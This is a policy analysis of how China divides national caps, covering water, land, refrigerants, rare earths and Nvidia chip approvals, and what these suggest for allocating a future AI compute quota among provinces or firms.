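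Provinces and cities have filled the gap with their own targets. Guangdong announced in November 2026 that it would try to reach 4,000 EFLOPS by 2030 (网易, *广东：到2030年，广东全域智算规模力争达到4000 EFlops（FP16）*, 2026). Zhejiang's plan, described by the industry newspaper 中国电子报 (2025), covers only AI capacity that companies offer through public clouds.

| Who set the target | AI computing capacity | Year |
|---|---|---|
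| Beijing, for the whole country | 9,800 EFLOPS | 2030 |
| Guangdong | 4,000 EFLOPS | 2030 |
| Ulanqab (the mayor's hope) | Over 1,000 EFLOPS | 2030 |
| Chongqing | 100 EFLOPS | 2027 |
| Zhejiang | 60 EFLOPS in public clouds | 2027 |

Guangdong's target is larger than the AI capacity of all China in September 2026. It is 41 percent of the national goal for 2030, though the province has only about 9 percent of the population. Guangdong and the city of Ulanqab would account for more than half of the national goal. That would leave about 4,800 EFLOPS for the rest of the country, including Hohhot, which already has 211.

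Guangdong isn't breaking any rule, because the national figure is a target, not a limit. The province could also have published its 4,000 EFLOPS figure without expecting to reach it. If Beijing later divided a quota according to provincial plans, a province that had published a modest but honest target would get a smaller share.

A province that wanted to follow the 2024 plan would also have trouble working out what it had to do. The four agencies told local governments to divide up tasks and assign responsibility, which is how Beijing normally enforces a binding target, but the plan set no figure for each province. A governor who approved too many centers therefore missed no target that the Party could use in an evaluation.

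### Did the curbs reduce construction?

The best early evidence comes from Reuters, which examined government procurement documents for computing data centers. State purchases rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, the year of the half-full rule. The jump shows that the rule had no quick effect, but it doesn't prove that governments and state bodies ignored it, because they had probably planned many of those purchases before July.

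Reuters also counted 11 canceled projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025, about six times as many per year. But state spending had grown tenfold, so cancellations may have risen more slowly than the number of projects. Reuters took the cancellations as a sign that local governments doubted they would earn their money back. That is a more likely explanation for most of them than an order from Beijing, since about 14 of the 18 months came before the March 20 cutoff.

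Purchases in 2025 had reached 12.4 billion yuan by late July. At that pace, the year's total would have been about 22 billion yuan, slightly less than in 2024, but it may have been higher because Chinese agencies tend to spend heavily toward the end of the year. If growth did stop, the cause may have been the NDRC's scrutiny, the shortage of chips, or both. Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, when it was the best AI chip the company was allowed to sell to China.

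These purchases are only a small part of the industry. Total investment in intelligent computing infrastructure in the first three quarters of 2026 was about 30 times the state procurement that Reuters found for all of 2024. Carriers and private companies do so much of the building that even fully effective limits on local governments could have made little difference to the national total.

### Buying servers instead of buildings

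By spring 2026, local governments had found ways around the limits, according to Liaowang. In some places, a private company leads, combines its own construction with leasing, and helps attract firms to the city. In others, a state company buys servers without building a computing center and provides local computing power to small firms.

The head of a state company in eastern China told the magazine that the second method avoids "window guidance", the informal, unpublished instructions from central officials that are binding in practice. It also ties up less cash, leaves the company owning the chips, and still helps the government attract investment.

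Suppose a state company puts 200 servers with eight AI chips each into a half-empty telecom building. The city gains 1,600 chips without building anything. The servers also fill empty racks, which raises the occupancy rate that determines whether the city may plan a new large center. A city with a rate below 50 percent could use this method to get around one restriction and qualify for an exemption from another.

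Buying servers for empty buildings may be less wasteful than what it replaces, and Beijing wanted cities to use those buildings. The money is still wasted if customers don't come. Liaowang mentions one place that built a large center although local demand was less than a third of its capacity.

Window guidance is quick to issue and easy to adjust, but it is poorly suited to this kind of dispute. Because it is unpublished, a company can't look up whether buying servers counts as building a center, and a central official who wants to punish the company has no rule to cite. The limits also apply to building centers and to investment by local governments and state firms, whereas a compute quota would have to apply to the chips themselves, regardless of who bought them or where they were installed.

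### Did the curbs move construction?

Critics who say the curbs failed have stronger evidence in the workarounds and Guangdong's enormous target than in the growth of national capacity. Beijing never tried to limit total capacity and was financing much of the expansion. Demand for AI also rose so fast that many centers planned without customers later found some.

China added roughly 1,660 EFLOPS of AI capacity between June 2025 and July 2026. By the end of that period, fewer than 370 EFLOPS were outside the eight hubs and the three newer power-and-computing zones. Even if all of that outside capacity was added during those 13 months, the hubs and zones would have received about 78 percent of the growth, well above the 60 percent Beijing wanted. The figures come from two agencies that may count differently.

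Electricity use supports the same conclusion. Data centers in the hubs increased their consumption by an average of 39.5 percent a year over the past three years and accounted for most of the national increase, according to People's Daily. At that rate, consumption grows to 2.7 times its starting level in three years. In the Horinger district of Hohhot, 26 computing centers had entered large-scale construction by the end of October, CCTV.com reported.

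It is harder to say how much Beijing's rules contributed to this. The hub regions include Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, where many AI companies are based, and Inner Mongolia, where electricity is cheap. Companies would have built a large share of their centers in these places without any instruction. Beijing also made the target easier to hit by adding three zones to the list of preferred places. A fair test would compare the hubs' share of new projects before and after July 2024, and separate projects that needed local government money from those that didn't.

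State procurement in early 2025 fits the official plan less well. Reuters found that most of the 12.4 billion yuan went to Xinjiang. Beijing wanted spending to move west, but Xinjiang is outside the eight hubs.

There is also some evidence of a shift toward larger projects. The Bank of China's program would average about 3 billion yuan for each of its 100 centers if all the money went to them, more than the district-owned project in Longgang will cost. National approval, purchase agreements and renewable power all favor companies that can afford specialists to handle them. A ban on small local government projects should have a similar effect, at least where governments disclose their involvement.

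The curbs probably helped steer large projects toward the hubs, where the market was already taking many of them, but did much less to change what local governments wanted. The success of counties in attracting data centers, which Chen describes, is consistent with this. Jiashan's center, for example, is inside the Yangtze Delta hub's designated cluster, where Beijing asked builders to go. Dongguan's planned 100-billion-yuan park is a harder case. It is in the Greater Bay Area hub region and would count toward the hubs' share of new capacity, but it is outside the region's designated cluster, which is in Shaoguan, in northern Guangdong. If Beijing lets Dongguan build the park at full size, the NDRC's rule that large centers belong in the clusters will have little force on the coast.

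## What happened when China divided national caps among provinces?

Beijing has never capped provinces' computing power, but it has capped other things, including their energy use. Two caps with especially long records are those on the water that provinces may take from the Yellow River and the farmland that their cities may build on. According to the main statistical study of the river scheme, provinces used more water after Beijing divided the river's water among them, and use fell only after a central agency took control of the flow. Cities kept closer to their land quotas, but Beijing favored poorer regions when it allocated these, which slowed productivity growth on the coast.

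### The 1987 division of the Yellow River

The Yellow River crosses nine provinces between the Tibetan Plateau and the Bohai Sea, and canals carry some of its water to two more, Hebei and Tianjin. By the 1970s, farms and cities were taking so much water that the river sometimes dried up before it reached the sea. People's Daily Online's *Three hydrological stations reveal China's efforts to protect the Yellow River* (2026) reports that this happened in 19 of the years between 1972 and 1996.

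In 1987 the State Council approved a plan for dividing the Yellow River's water, the first such plan for any large river in China. The plan covered 58 billion cubic meters a year, according to *Thirty Years of the Yellow River Water Allocation Scheme and future Prospect* (2018). The provinces received 37 billion, and the other 21 billion was to stay in the river, mainly to wash silt out to sea.

Planners began with each province's actual use in 1980 and adjusted it for local needs and development plans, according to a study of river allocation by Zuo, Wu and colleagues (2020). They also forecast what each province would need in 2000, according to *Multi-Objective Optimal Allocation of River Basin Water Resources under Full Probability Scenarios*. The final figures came from expert reviews and negotiations. Shandong, the last province on the river, got the largest share, 7 billion cubic meters.

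This method favored provinces that already used a lot of water or planned to. Qinghai, where the river rises, was poor in the 1980s and got only 1.41 billion cubic meters. The method also gave each province a reason to exaggerate its needs, and central planners would probably have had trouble noticing because they knew less than the provincial government did about its canals, crops and factories.

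### Why provinces used more water afterward

For its first decade, the scheme had little force. Provinces ran their own canals and pumps, and no central body could reliably stop a province from taking too much. The shares were also fixed amounts, not percentages of the flow, so in a dry year an upstream province could take its full share and leave Shandong with the shortage.

The planners had also overestimated the flow. The river's volume fell below 45 billion cubic meters in 2003, according to Circle of Blue's *Water allocations for the Yellow River Basin’s nine provinces*. With 21 billion left in the river, the provinces would have had 24 billion to divide that year, about two-thirds of their allocation under the scheme.

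To tell whether the scheme changed water use, researchers must estimate what the provinces would have used without it. *Quantifying the effects of institutional shifts on water governance* (Song, Wen and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called differenced synthetic control. The method builds a weighted average of places that the policy did not affect, with weights chosen so that the average's water use tracked the basin's before the policy. Any gap between the two after the policy is the estimated effect. The "differenced" version compares changes in water use instead of absolute amounts, which helps when no other place uses as much water as the basin.

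By this estimate, the 1987 scheme raised water use by 5.75 percent. In a basin that would otherwise have used 30 billion cubic meters, that is an extra 1.7 billion, more than Qinghai's share.

Song and colleagues blame a mismatch between the river and the institutions that managed it. The river is a single system, but the scheme left each province to manage its own part, which encouraged the provinces to compete for the water.

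Planners had based the shares on past use, which probably made this worse. Provincial officials could expect high use to count as proof of need if Beijing ever revised the scheme, so saving water would have weakened their province's claim. Fear of shortages also led some places to draw off and store water before the river ran dry, which made it run dry sooner.

The study can't show which of these motives mattered most. Its estimate also assumes that the comparison places still resembled the basin after 1987, when farming and industry were changing quickly across China. *黄河“八七”分水方案实施30 a回顾与展望* (王煜, 彭少明 and colleagues, 2019), a Chinese review of the scheme's first 30 years, takes the more favorable view that the scheme restrained the growth of demand. The two studies may be using different baselines. A province that planned to double its water use but raised it by only half would have shown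 restraint compared with its own plans, yet could still have used more than a similar province outside the basin.

Provinces responded differently. Song, Wang and Fu (2023), in *Institutional impacts on the evolution of the Yellow River, China*, simulated how water users made decisions under the quotas. In their model, some areas tended to ignore the limits while other provinces began to save water.

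### The basin commission takes control

In the drought of 1997, 704 kilometers of the lower Yellow River had no water for 226 days, according to *Yellow River water rebalanced by human regulation*. The following year the central government capped how much water each province could take and authorized the Yellow River Conservancy Commission to manage the whole river. The commission first reserves enough water to keep the river healthy, then divides the rest according to the year's conditions, so every province's allowance shrinks in a dry year.

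The commission has less formal power than the provinces it supervises. It reports to the Ministry of Water Resources, and its members are bureaucrats rather than representatives of the regions, as the blog Water Diplomacy points out. It could still restrain the provinces because the State Council backed it and it could direct water releases from the main dams.

The commission can also detect overuse without inspecting every pump. Suppose the river carries 1,000 cubic meters per second into a province that may take 200. Leaving aside tributaries and evaporation, a gauge at the downstream border should show 800. If it shows 700, the province has taken 100 more than its share. The river has more than 180 measuring stations, according to People's Daily Online. The *Yellow River Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2022) includes controlling the flow at such points among its principles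 for allocating water.

The central government controls how much water each province gets but leaves most decisions about dividing it among cities and irrigation districts to the province. Under the same law, the provincial water department draws up a plan, the provincial government approves it, and the basin authority receives a copy for the record.

Song and colleagues found that the 1998 reform reduced water use, as intended. Enforcing the quotas also ended more than two decades of interruptions to the Yellow River's flow, according to *Can water allocation in the Yellow River basin be improved?* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2015). Xinhua's *Yellow River records 27 consecutive years of uninterrupted flow* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the river had flowed without interruption for 27 years.

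### Overuse and the dispute over new shares

The commission has kept the river flowing, but several provinces still appear to use more than their 1987 shares. The table uses figures collected by Zuo and colleagues, in billions of cubic meters.

| Province | 1987 share | Use in 2017 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 7.00 | 9.09 | +30% |
| Inner Mongolia | 5.86 | 7.50 | +28% |
| Henan | 5.54 | 6.53 | +18% |
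| Shanxi | 4.31 | 4.48 | +4% |
| Ningxia | 4.00 | 4.10 | +2% |
| Shaanxi | 3.80 | 5.27 | +39% |
| Gansu | 3.04 | 3.38 | +11% |
| Hebei and Tianjin | 2.00 | 0.23 | −89% |
| Qinghai | 1.41 | 1.12 | −21% |
| Sichuan | 0.04 | 0.02 | −48% |
| Total | 37.00 | 41.71 | +13% |

Shandong and Inner Mongolia exceeded their shares every year from 2008 to 2017, but the table probably overstates the excess. Zuo and colleagues write that Shanxi has not used up its share, although their own figure for its 2017 use is higher than that share. The usage figures may therefore include water that the scheme did not divide, such as groundwater.

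The same researchers propose new shares based on six rules, which they weighted with the help of 180 questionnaires collected mostly through experts' chat groups. The rules produce such different shares that almost any province could find a reasonable-sounding one that favored it. Shandong would get 10.9 billion cubic meters if shares were based on GDP alone, but only 0.6 billion if they were based on area within the river basin. Qinghai would get 0.8 billion by GDP and 6.9 billion by area.

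The combined formula would reward past overuse to some extent. Shandong would gain 0.44 billion cubic meters, partly because of its large population and economy and partly because it already uses so much water. Hebei and Tianjin would lose about half their share, entirely because they use so little. A province that expected Beijing to adopt such a formula would have a strong reason to use all the water it was allotted.

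Beijing has been slow to revise the 1987 shares of Yellow River water, which were still in place in September 2024, when Xi Jinping called for "steadily" adjusting them. Some provinces have long wanted a revision, and the downstream provinces can now draw water from the Yangtze, which weakens their claim to so much of the Yellow River.

The 1987 scheme did not create a market, but trading has given water users some flexibility. Since 2003, factories in Ningxia and Inner Mongolia have been able to pay for lining leaky irrigation canals in return for rights to the water saved. Most of these deals move water between users in the same province, so they do little for a province that is short of water overall.

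### How Beijing divides land for construction

China's central government limits how much farmland cities may build on to protect the country's food supply. Beijing divides a yearly quota for new construction land among the provinces, which divide it among their cities, and the cities pass some of it on to counties. A city without enough quota can't legally turn more fields into factories or apartment blocks. The quota is also worth money to local governments, because they sell the rights to use urban land.

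Until 2003, fast-growing cities with high demand for land generally got larger quotas. Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao, who took office that year, shifted quota inland to reduce the gap between the coast and the interior. The inland share of new urban land rose from under 30 percent in 2003 to 60 percent in 2015, according to *Place-Based Land Policy and Spatial Misallocation* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026).

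Some inland areas received more land quota than they could use at first. Fang and colleagues found that inland land use began to rise quickly only about two years after the quotas did, while eastern provinces used nearly all of theirs. Xiao and Zhao (2015), in *Fixing China's Distorted Urban Land Quota System*, describe idle land and unused quotas while many cities were short of land.

Local governments knew best how much land they needed and how much of their existing land stood empty. Beijing could see new buildings in satellite images, but these didn't show whether a half-empty industrial park would find tenants. Outsiders know even less, because individual prefectures' quotas are confidential. Fang and colleagues had to estimate them from provincial quotas and the size of each city's built-up area.

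### What the inland tilt cost

To measure the policy's effect, Fang and colleagues compared the average productivity of industrial firms in eastern and inland prefectures from 2001 to 2007. The gap between the two regions narrowed by 5 to 7 percent after 2003, mostly because productivity grew more slowly in the east. Inland firms did not improve significantly. Land and housing in the east became more expensive relative to the interior, and fewer workers moved to the east.

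Productivity in the two regions followed similar trends before 2003, which supports the comparison, but the data include only two years before the change. China also joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, which could have affected coastal exporters differently. The researchers got similar results when they looked only at non-exporting firms, so trade is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

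To estimate the national cost, they built a model in which workers choose where to live and firms compete for space. In the model, when land is scarce in a productive city, firms have less room to expand and high rents keep workers away. The city then loses some of the productivity that comes from having many workers and firms close together.

If Beijing had kept the pre-2003 method of dividing the same total amount of land, national output in 2010 would have been 1.8 percent higher, according to the model. Although the new policy helped underdeveloped areas, workers from those areas would have earned 1.6 percent more under the old method, because more of them could have moved to better-paid jobs.

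The total cap reduced output more than Beijing's division of it did. Removing the land quota would have raised output by 7.9 percent in 2010, so the inland tilt accounted for less than a quarter of the estimated loss. Fang and colleagues suggest giving more land to productive cities, taxing some of the extra income and sending the money to poorer regions. Inland workers would do better under this plan, though inland leaders might prefer land they control to money that Beijing could later cut.

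Land quotas still favor inland provinces, according to Fang and colleagues, although the procedure has changed. In 2020 the Ministry of Natural Resources began assigning quota directly to major projects when it approved their land. It tied the quota for other projects to how much idle land a place put back into use. A province with major approved projects can therefore get land for them without relying on a general regional share, while a province that leaves land idle gets less quota for its other projects.

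### Chongqing's land tickets

Local governments legally enlarged their land quotas through a policy called quota linking, which lets a government build on more land near its cities if it clears rural buildings and restores that land to farming. By 2013, Beijing had allowed 29 provinces to try quota linking or a related scheme (Xiao and Zhao 2017).

Chongqing turned this into a market in 2008. Fan describes how it works in *Farmland Regulation, Structural Change and Agricultural Development*. A rural household that gives up its house plot and turns it back into farmland earns a "land ticket" for the same area. Developers have to buy tickets before bidding for urban land.

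For example, if households in a mountain county restore 10 hectares to farmland, a developer can use their tickets to build on 10 hectares of fields at the edge of Chongqing city. The total area of farmland stays the same, but its quality may fall because a hectare of mountainside usually produces less grain than one of flat land beside a city.

Chongqing is about the size of Austria, so a ticket can transfer the right to build from a village with a shrinking population to a growing city far away. But tickets can be traded only within Chongqing. In 2018 the central government began letting some very poor areas sell surplus quota to richer provinces, though it controls the amounts and prices.

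Demand in the ticket market began to fall after about four years, according to *Dipiao Chinese Approach to Transfer Land Development Rights* (Chen, Yu and Choguill, 2020). Supply eventually reached about three times demand, and sellers couldn't attract buyers by charging less because there was a minimum price. Some households therefore had to wait longer to be paid for the land they had given up.

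The market was also controversial. Xiao reports in *Making Land Fly* that officials from across the country came to study the land markets in Chongqing and Chengdu, while critics argued that governments were using them to take land from peasants who did not want to give it up. *The Policy Effectiveness and Citizen Feedback of Transferable Development Rights (TDR) Program* (2025) is more positive, saying the tickets played a pivotal role in bringing rural land into the market. Both views may be right, since a scheme can move land to where people want to build and still pay villagers too little.

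### How compute differs from water and land

Compute has some of the features that made water and land hard to divide. Local officials know more than Beijing does about which computing centers are busy, and they could cite existing machines or ambitious plans to get a bigger share. One province could also have unused quota while another did not have enough, as happened with land.

Overuse of a compute quota would be much harder to notice than overuse of water, though. When Inner Mongolia takes too much from the Yellow River, less water reaches Shandong, so Shandong has reason to complain. An extra 10 EFLOPS in Guangdong would not reduce the compute available in Gansu, and no gauge at the provincial border would detect it. Satellites can find a new data center, as they can find a factory on farmland, but they can't count the chips inside.

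Chips also have much shorter working lives than industrial parks, which a city may keep for decades even if they are badly placed. When an owner retires its chips, Beijing could give their quota to another province. This would make mistakes easier to correct, but provinces would have to bargain over shares more often.

The short working life of AI hardware also makes it expensive to build capacity just to claim a larger share of the quota, whereas an irrigation canal built to claim more water can still water fields 30 years later.

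Compute differs from land mainly in that coastal firms can rent chips in Gansu without moving there. Much of the harm that Fang and colleagues found came from keeping firms and workers out of productive cities, so giving the interior a large share of compute should do less harm than giving it a large share of land. But if inland provinces reserved their chips for local firms, coastal companies would be short of compute, much as coastal cities were short of land.

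## Which national caps does Beijing give straight to firms?

China's central government divides at least two national caps directly among companies, bypassing the provinces. These caps limit hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases, and rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. Beijing has also chosen which companies may buy one model of Nvidia's advanced AI chips. The refrigerant cap is the closest parallel to a compute quota because an international treaty fixes China's total.

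### A treaty limit on refrigerants

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) cool homes, cars and refrigerators. They replaced gases that destroy the ozone layer, but they trap a lot of heat. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to add HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting gases. The Kigali Amendment took effect for China in September 2021.

The amendment limits both production and consumption, measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which weights each gas by how much it warms the climate. According to UNEP, the UN's environment agency, a country's production excludes gas that it destroys or turns into other chemicals, and its consumption is production plus imports minus exports.

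China's baselines for HFC production and use are its averages for 2020 to 2022, plus 65 percent of its baselines for HCFCs, the older gases that HFCs are replacing. The production baseline is 1.853 billion tonnes and the use baseline is 905 million, according to a national plan published on 中国政府网, the central government's website. China had to freeze production and use at these levels in 2024, and must cut both to 10 percent below baseline in 2029 and 80 percent below in 2045.

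The Ministry of Ecology and Environment turns these limits into company quotas each year. For 2026 it set ceilings of 1.853 billion tonnes for production, 895 million for production sold at home and 10 million for imports, according to the broker 国信证券 (2026). It considered applications from 65 companies and issued production quotas for 797,800 tonnes of actual gas. The production ceiling stays the same in 2027, the financial news site 中财网 reported in November.

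The ministry keeps part of China's treaty limit in reserve. Vice-minister Xu Bijiu said in September 2026 that production quotas for 2027 would probably be at least 380 million tonnes, or about a fifth, below the limit, according to National Business Daily. Most of this reserve probably comes from the HCFC part of the baseline, which does not correspond to any company's past HFC output. In 2024 the ministry withheld that part and said it would decide later how to use it.

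### How the ministry calculates a company's share

The ministry's draft plan for 2024 gives a simple formula. For each gas, a company's yearly quota is its average output in the three baseline years:

quota = (output in 2020 + output in 2021 + output in 2022) ÷ 3

A company that made 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 tonnes would get a quota of 50,000. The ministry sent outside auditors and technical experts to check the figures of every HFC producer in the country.

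The ministry also calculates how much of this gas the company may sell in China. Suppose the company made a quarter of the national output, and China exported 100,000 tonnes a year. The ministry would assign it a quarter of those exports, 25,000 tonnes, regardless of how much it actually exported, and let it sell the remaining 25,000 tonnes of its quota at home.

Producers apply directly to the ministry, and the formula does not include provinces. A company that moves its factory to another province takes its quota with it.

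With the ministry's approval, producers can transfer quota for the same gas to each other, either for a year or permanently. A company can also convert some of its quota from one gas to another, as long as the total warming effect does not rise. The 2024 draft let a company raise its quota for any gas by at most 10 percent this way. The 2026 limit is 30 percent, which helps companies that make several gases. After the mid-year changes in September 2026, the national total was only 1,141 tonnes lower and company totals had barely changed, according to 第一财经's *华泰证券：看好HFCs产业链保持较高景气* (2026).

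Zhejiang Sanmei's half-year report for 2026 gives one company's quotas.

| Gas | Sanmei's capacity, tonnes a year | Its 2026 quota, tonnes | Share of national quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-134a | 65,000 | 49,900 | 23.60% |
| HFC-125 | 52,000 | 30,800 | 18.32% |
| HFC-32 | 40,000 | 33,100 | 11.71% |
| HFC-143a | 10,000 | 6,300 | 13.88% |

Sanmei is allowed to use about 72 percent of its total capacity for these gases. It makes refrigerants in Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Fujian, so if Beijing distributed the quotas through the provinces, the company would have to bargain with three governments.

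### Producing more to get more

Producers knew in advance that their output from 2020 to 2022 would count toward their quotas. According to Sanmei's report, the prospect of quotas set off a wave of factory building. New capacity opened in 2019, and during the baseline years supply exceeded demand and prices fell. In its explanatory note on the 2024 plan, the ministry acknowledges that producers had kept supply high to get larger quotas. It held back part of the national allowance partly because issuing all of it would have made the glut worse.

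Under the formula, an extra 3,000 tonnes in 2021 added 1,000 tonnes to a company's quota in 2024 and later years. Juhua, the largest quota holder, sold its refrigerants for an average of 45,500 yuan a tonne in the first half of 2026, with a gross margin of 55 percent, according to 中财网. At that price and margin, 1,000 tonnes bring in about 25 million yuan of gross profit a year. A company could have sold the extra gas at a loss in 2021 and later earned back much more than it lost. Auditors looking for invented output would not have caught this, because the company really did produce the gas.

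Overproduction also raised China's treaty limit, because the national baseline uses the same three years. Beijing therefore had less reason to stop it than if the national total had already been fixed. *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*, from the environmental campaign group EIA, argues that the resulting cap leaves China room to increase its emissions. A compute treaty based on capacity in a future year would likewise give Beijing, as well as the provinces, a reason to want more chips installed before the count.

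### What the provinces still do

Provincial and city environment bureaus deal mostly with the smaller businesses that sell, use or handle the gases. In Chongqing, district bureaus guide sellers, repair firms, recyclers and small users through online registration, according to 重庆市生态环境局's *关于加强消耗臭氧层物质（ODS）和氢氟碳化物(HFCs)备案管理工作的通知*. These businesses must report their activity and keep records for at least three years.

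In Shanghai, sellers register with their district and may buy only from quota holders and other registered sellers. The city also forbids new or expanded plants that make HFCs for refrigerants and similar uses, according to 上海市生态环境局's *关于贯彻落实《中国履行〈关于消耗臭氧层物质的蒙特利尔议定书〉国家方案（2025—2030年）》的通知* (2025). A local government therefore can't claim a larger share for its area by building another factory.

The central ministry decides how much each factory may make, but it relies partly on inspections by local bureaus to catch overproduction. A February 2026 circular makes production without a quota, or above one, a priority for environment authorities, according to IGSD's *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs*.

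### How provinces lost the rare-earth quotas

Provinces used to divide the rare-earth quotas, but Beijing took over. The land ministry began capping rare-earth mining in 2006. It gave each producing province a yearly tonnage, which provincial officials divided among the mines.

Unlicensed mines kept supplying a large part of the market, especially in the southern hills of Jiangxi and Guangdong, where a small crew could extract rare earths from clay with chemicals. Some county governments tolerated the mines because they brought jobs and revenue. In 2011 the State Council called for a crackdown and for mergers that would give three companies at least 80 percent of the southern industry. By the middle of the decade six large groups held the quotas, and by 2024 only China Rare Earth Group and China Northern Rare Earth did.

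The provinces still have some stake in the quotas. Northern Rare Earth, which received most of the mining quota in 2024, belongs to a steel group controlled by Inner Mongolia's government. Inner Mongolia therefore still gains from the company's quota, though it no longer divides a quota among mines.

National regulations that took effect in October 2024 gave the rare earth quota system a firmer legal basis, and three central bodies added detailed rules in 2025. According to Xinhua's *China issues interim rules on rare earth management* (2025), MIIT, the NDRC and the Ministry of Natural Resources set yearly totals for mining and processing, then allocate them to companies. MIIT leads the decision on which companies may mine, according to SunSirs' *Chinese Government Issues* (2025), a notice on a commodity-price site.

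The 2025 rules also put imported raw materials under the quota (Xu, 2025, *China Issues New Rules to Tighten Rare Earth Management*). Without this rule, a company that had used up its quota could keep its plant running on foreign ore. Every month, companies must submit data to a national tracking platform on where their products go.

The three bodies weigh economic goals, reserves, the state of the industry, environmental protection and market demand, but the published rules give no formula for combining these factors. A rare-earth company that wants a larger quota therefore has to persuade officials that it deserves one. Refrigerant makers can check their quotas by calculation. The rare-earth process is also less open. MIIT published the 2025 rules on August 22, although they had been in force since July 28, according to CISTEC, a Japanese organization that studies export controls.

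### Choosing who may buy Nvidia chips

China has not announced a national quota for AI chips, but central officials have decided which companies could buy some chips. In September 2025 the Party's cyberspace office told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop buying one of Nvidia's less powerful chips, the Financial Times reported.

In December 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell a much better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. The next month, Beijing let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, while other companies joined a queue, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and carried by The Standard as *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. DeepSeek also received approval, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek reportedly gets China's approval to buy NVIDIA's H200 AI chips*.

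An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates at about the same speed, so the 400,000 H200s assigned to the three companies would provide about 396 EFLOPS. That is 21 percent of the AI capacity that the NDRC reported for all of China in March 2026. The assignment still fell far short of demand, because Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to Parameter's *Nvidia NVDA stock China clears H200 chip imports for ByteDance Alibaba Tencent*.

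The approvals are better evidence of who makes such decisions than of how well the method works. Beijing granted them before it had settled its conditions, and one of Reuters' sources said the licenses were too restrictive and companies were not yet placing orders. Washington also had to approve the buyers. By May it had cleared about ten, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips to them, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*. Trivium China's *US approves Chinese firms to buy Nvidia H200s* (2026) reports that the American licenses allowed purchases of up to 75,000 chips, apparently per company.

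There is less public information about Chinese-made chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that officials were helping decide who got the output of SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, and were giving priority to Huawei. This divided factory capacity among companies that design chips, but did not determine which AI companies or computing centers received the finished chips.

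None of these reports describes provinces taking part in the decisions. Provinces could still compete for the chips afterward, because the reported approvals specify a buyer but not a site. ByteDance, which rents nearly all of its data-center space, could put its H200s in Inner Mongolia, Hebei or anywhere else with enough power. A provincial leader who wanted them would have to attract ByteDance with land and electricity, as before.

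### Why Beijing bypasses the provinces

The number of companies involved seems to explain these choices best. HFC quotas had 65 applicants nationwide, few enough for a ministry to deal with each one. It could not easily do that with users of the gases, and the 2024 draft does not require them to have quotas. In 2024, Shanghai alone confirmed 17 users and 83 sellers of the older HCFCs, according to 上海市生态环境局, while the ministry handled 20 companies there. Land and water have far more users, and Beijing divides both by province.

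Beijing has a further reason to keep control of rare earths and AI chips, because both matter to the armed forces and to China's dispute with the United States. Officials may not want 31 provincial governments making separate decisions about them. But strategic value can't be a requirement for dealing directly with firms, because the ministry also does this with producers of refrigerants, which have little strategic value.

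Foreign scrutiny is a weaker explanation. It fits the refrigerant case, since China has to answer to other governments for its national total. But in 2009 China also pledged internationally to cut carbon emissions per unit of GDP, and it then divided that target among the provinces. The comparison is imperfect because the pledge was voluntary and looser than a treaty limit. Dividing the target among companies instead would have been impractical, because nearly every business in China uses energy.

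Beijing's move away from provincial quotas for rare earths is partly explained by their failure to stop illegal mining, but local failure doesn't explain the refrigerant system, which was central from the start. The environment ministry explained in its note that China had issued quotas for ozone-depleting gases for more than 20 years, that companies understood the method, and that it wanted to avoid disrupting the market. Officials given a new quota to divide may reuse the system they already run. If MIIT managed a compute quota, it might therefore divide it among listed companies, as with rare earths, while the NDRC might divide it among provinces because it has more practice with provincial targets.

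It would therefore matter a great deal whether a compute treaty capped new chips or all chips in use. A cap on new chips could work like the HFC system, because only a few manufacturers and importers would need quotas. A cap on all chips in use would cover far more owners.

### Incumbents and newcomers

Giving quotas to existing companies makes those companies more valuable. Juhua holds 299,900 tonnes of HFC quota, or 37.58 percent of the national total. Together with Sanmei's quota for four gases, the two Zhejiang-based companies hold more than half. The province has a direct interest in this allocation because it controls Juhua's parent company.

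In the first half of 2026, Juhua's profit rose 29 percent to 2.65 billion yuan. Sanmei sold 2 percent less refrigerant than a year earlier, but its average price rose 22 percent. Higher material costs may explain some of the price increase, since the price Sanmei paid for sulfuric acid more than doubled. Still, the companies could raise prices knowing that no competitor could open a new factory and undercut them.

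Guosen Securities (国信证券) reported that producers of HFC-125 went further, deliberately leaving quota unused and restricting supply, which pushed up the price. Brokers who follow these companies mostly praise this as discipline, but it makes air conditioners more expensive. A company with a large compute quota could do the same by keeping chips idle or refusing to rent them to smaller competitors. Beijing could respond by taking back unused quota.

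Newcomers have few ways to get quota. Under the 2024 draft, a plant that legally began producing HFCs after the end of 2022 gets no quota from the formula and must get it from an existing holder. That holder is also a competitor, and may refuse to sell or charge most of what the newcomer hoped to earn. New importers had a slightly easier route, because the ministry proposed raising the import quota by 20 percent and reserving the increase for companies with no import record.

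When no formula sets their share, companies must persuade officials. Those seeking H200s had to wait behind three of China's largest technology companies. A small laboratory might make better use of 1,000 chips than Tencent would, but it has fewer people to argue its case in Beijing.

The environment ministry made one exception, for HFC-23, a gas that chip factories use for etching. China's use of it for this and other controlled purposes rose from 1,180 tonnes in 2020 to 2,000 in 2022. An average of past output would have left chipmakers short, so the ministry let HFC-23 producers apply for what they needed and scheduled two more rounds during 2024 that were also open to new applicants. This approach suits a fast-growing industry better. China's AI capacity is growing much faster than HFC-23 use did, so shares based on a three-year average would be out of date before Beijing issued them.

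## Would a compute quota be divided by region before it reached firms?

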